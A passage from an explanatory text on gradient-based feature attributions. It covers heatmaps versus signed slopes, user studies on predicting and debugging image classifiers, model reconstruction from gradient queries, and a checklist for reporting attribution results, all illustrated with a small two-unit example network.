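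Sufficiency requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a second input. This is possible when the explanation is that a photograph contains a zebra or that a point lies inside a box. But a local linear model often comes without a stated region where it holds, so nobody can tell where it applies. If the rule from (1, 1) predicts 8 at (3, 1), where the network outputs 6, the rule may be inaccurate or it may have been applied too far from (1, 1). Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess LIME, SHAP and gradients only for consistency.

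Gradients alone are not fully consistent. Suppose a lender approves an application when the example network's output exceeds 1. The gradient is (3, 1) at both (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.5), but the output is 2 at the first point and 0.6 at the second, so the lender approves the first application and rejects the second. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that slopes determine a function only up to a constant, and that a complete explanation must include that constant.

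Here the offset is −2, and the rule 3·x1 + x2 − 2 gives the correct output at both points. Consistency as defined above is still imperfect, because the two inputs have the same rule but different labels. That definition compares only the labels, but a reader can put the new values of x1 and x2 into a linear rule. A fairer test for slopes compares the rule's prediction at x′ with the network's output there, which measures fidelity. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this doesn't make it any better at predicting the effect of a change.

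### A heatmap and a sentence

A heatmap of the gradient for the example network at (1, 1) would have two squares, with the one for x1 three times as bright as the one for x2. The functions 3·x1 + x2, −3·x1 − x2 and 0.03·x1 + 0.01·x2 would all produce this heatmap if the software takes absolute values and rescales them so that the largest has full brightness. If brightness is proportional to the size of the slope, a reader can predict that a small change to x1 moves the output three times as far as an equal change to x2. The heatmap doesn't show the direction or size of either effect, or how large a change can be before the three-to-one ratio stops holding.

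This differs from the statement "With x2 held at 1 and x1 between 1/3 and 2, one more unit of x1 raises the output by 3." The output is 2 at x1 = 1, so a reader can predict 3.5 at x1 = 1.5 and 0.5 at x1 = 0.5. Both predictions are correct, and the statement would have been false if either had been wrong. It makes no prediction for x1 = 3, so it doesn't lead the reader to the wrong answer of 8.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list a common misreading of scores, which is that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the feature's score. They write that no standard method supports this claim without strong assumptions about how the data arise. When the score is a contribution, the claim is usually false even as a description of the model. But when the score is a slope with a tested range, the claim is about the network's function, and a reader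 can confirm it by running the network, without any assumptions about the data.

Their warning does apply to claims about people or flats. The statement about x1 holds x2 fixed, but a rise in a person's income usually changes other inputs too, like the taxes in the bank example. Predicting whether the person would actually become more likely to repay a loan also requires a causal model of borrowers, which the network's gradient doesn't supply.

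Photographs are harder to describe this way because one can have 150,528 slopes, which is too many to read. But a reader can make a single prediction about a whole patch of pixels. If the slopes in the patch add up to 50, brightening every pixel in it by 0.01 should raise the output by about 0.5. The reader can check how far this prediction holds by running the network on a few brightened images. A heatmap could still help the reader choose the patch.

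### People predicting a classifier's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people to predict what an image classifier will do. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three experiments. After excluding uncooperative participants, they analysed about 240 people in each, or roughly 30 per condition. Each person went through three rounds:

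1. In training, the person saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most conditions, a heatmap for each image.
2. In the test, the person guessed the classifier's prediction for seven new images, without heatmaps.

Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevented people from reading the predicted class off the map. One group saw no heatmaps. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas that were unrelated to the classifier, to account for the possibility that any map might make people pay closer attention. The other six groups each saw maps from a different method.

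In the first task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its answers. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its predictions were again wrong. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks. An asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than no heatmap.

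| Heatmaps in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

Plain gradients raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the leaves. They had a small, non-significant effect on huskies and wolves and no effect on foxes. Grad-CAM, whose maps are much coarser, helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier used large areas of background. The gradient may have done better on leaves because fine detail, such as veins and edges, matters more there. SmoothGrad was the only method to help significantly in two tasks.

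The effect sizes (η², roughly the share of the variation in accuracy that the conditions account for) were 0.089 for huskies and wolves and 0.042 for leaves. Colin and colleagues describe these as medium and small. For foxes, the differences between conditions weren't significant.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the classifier's evidence is in an image but not what that evidence is. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help a person who can't tell which ear shape indicates a kit fox. They support this explanation by reporting that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to rule out that other differences between the tasks caused the result. Colin and colleagues also found that a common measure of faithfulness, how much the class score falls when high-scoring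 pixels are removed, did not predict which methods helped people.

The task required more than a gradient provides. Each map described the slopes at one training image, but the test images were different photographs, so participants had to infer a general rule, such as "snow means wolf", from 15 images and maps. The results therefore measure how well heatmaps suggest such rules. They don't show how well people could use a signed slope to predict the effect of a small change.

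### People looking for faults

Finding a fault in a model is a different task because the person has to notice something unexpected. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound and others had a deliberate fault. The table gives median ratings for three kinds of model.

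| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers rejected the models trained on wrong labels, the models with a randomised top layer and the models applied to unfamiliar breeds, mostly because they saw wrong predictions. They disagreed about the model that relied on the background. Most noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's.

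With plain gradients, the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the one that relied on the background. The maps may have helped, but the testers also saw the predictions, so the ratings don't isolate the maps' effect. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely less on predictions in tasks where they can't recognise a wrong answer. Few people can spot a misread X-ray, for example, though most can spot a mislabelled pug.

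Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They gave a similar task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. A control condition showed only predictions. The other conditions added SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

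None of the methods helped the uninformed group detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. In the informed group, only TCAV helped, and only with signals that were visible in the image. This study didn't test plain gradients on people, so its results for SmoothGrad apply to plain gradients only by analogy.

Gradient maps can miss a signal partly because they describe only small changes to an image's existing pixels. Suppose a network assigns an X-ray to a certain class whenever the image contains a particular hospital's tag. Adding the tag to an X-ray without one would change many pixels by a large amount, so the map for that X-ray may look normal. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects such a signal to compute the map on images that contain it, for the class that it indicates. This can confirm a suspicion but won't help a reader who doesn't already have one. Adebayo and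 colleagues also found that maps can wrongly suggest that a model relies on a signal it ignores, so a more direct test is to add the tag to other images and count how many predictions change.

### Recovering a network from many gradients

People in these studies saw pictures for a handful of images. A program that receives the signed numbers and chooses its own inputs can learn far more. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove that such a program can recover certain networks completely. The networks have the form

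f(x) = w_1·max(0, A_1·x) + … + w_h·max(0, A_h·x),

with d inputs, one hidden layer of h ReLU units and no biases. Each A_i is the list of input weights of one unit. The proof assumes that these lists are linearly independent, so there can be no more hidden units than inputs. Each query returns the output and the gradient at a chosen input. The program works in three steps:

1. Choose a random straight line through the input space. The gradient stays constant along it until a hidden unit switches.
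2. Find each switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The difference between the gradients on either side is w_i·A_i or its negative.
3. Use the outputs at 2h further inputs to set up linear equations that settle the signs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this recovers a function identical to f at every input, using on the order of h·log(h/δ) queries. The number of queries doesn't depend on d. It is close to the minimum, because the network has d·h + h weights and each query returns only about d numbers. A program that receives only outputs needs at least on the order of d·h queries.

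The example network has a bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the same idea works. Along the line x2 = 1, the gradient is (0, 0) up to x1 = 1/3, then (3, 1) up to x1 = 2, and (1, 5) after that. The first jump is (3, 1), so one unit switches where 3·x1 + x2 equals its value at (1/3, 1), which is 2. The second jump is (−2, 4), or −2·(1, −2), so the other unit switches where x1 − 2·x2 = 0. Both the output and the gradient are zero at the start of the line, so the formula for f needs no terms besides these two units.

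The recovered formula correctly predicts an output of −5 at (2, −1). The gradient at (1, 1) alone would predict 3, because it describes the function only locally. Three gradients and two switching points are enough to determine the whole function, provided we know that the network has one hidden layer with exactly two units. Otherwise, another unit could switch on somewhere that the line never reaches.

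For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients at a sample of inputs. On handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for a copy trained on outputs alone. On CIFAR-10, copying the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two deeper networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients worked as well as plain ones.

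These experiments measured how accurately the copy classified test images, which doesn't establish that it computes the same function as the original. A copy is also no easier to understand than the original, so a reader can use it to make predictions only by running it. Milli and colleagues conclude that companies may give away a secret model if they offer gradient explanations to anyone who asks.

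### What a report needs to contain

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature scores. They offer it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. It requires a report to state

1. the model and the exact output, such as a logit or a probability
2. what counts as a feature, and whether the display shows signed, absolute, rescaled or smoothed scores
3. the baseline
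4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the inputs were varied
5. the path or sampling method
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could affect this use.

A plain gradient has no baseline or path, so the third and fifth entries can be brief. The randomisation test adds little because plain gradients pass it automatically. The entry on how the scores are displayed matters more because a reader can't recover a sign or scale that the software has removed.

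A report can satisfy all ten items without letting a reader predict anything. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the measures for an image classifier are a stability score of 0.18 and an insertion score of 0.74. The insertion score summarises how quickly the output rises as high-scoring pixels are restored. A reader can't tell from either score how much the output would change if part of the image became brighter.

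Infidelity, another measure on their list, comes closer to measuring what a reader can predict. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, when the input changes are drawn from a stated noise distribution. For gradient scores, this is the mean squared error of the first-order rule over those changes. In the example network, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 around (1, 1), the square root of this error is about 0.7.

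A report meant for prediction should therefore add the output at the starting point, the units of the inputs, and a scope with its error. For the example network, these entries would be short:

| Entry | Example network at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Output | The network's only output, equal to 2 |
| Scores | Signed slopes of 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, per original unit |
| Rule | 2 + 3·(x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) |
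| Scope | Both inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Largest error | 1, at (1.5, 0.5) |
| Known failure | The rule predicts too high an output where x1 exceeds 2·x2 |

The largest error is exact here because the network has only two hidden units. For a large network, a researcher will usually have to estimate it from fresh inputs within the scope. Untested inputs may have larger errors, so the report should also give the number of inputs tested and how the researcher chose them.
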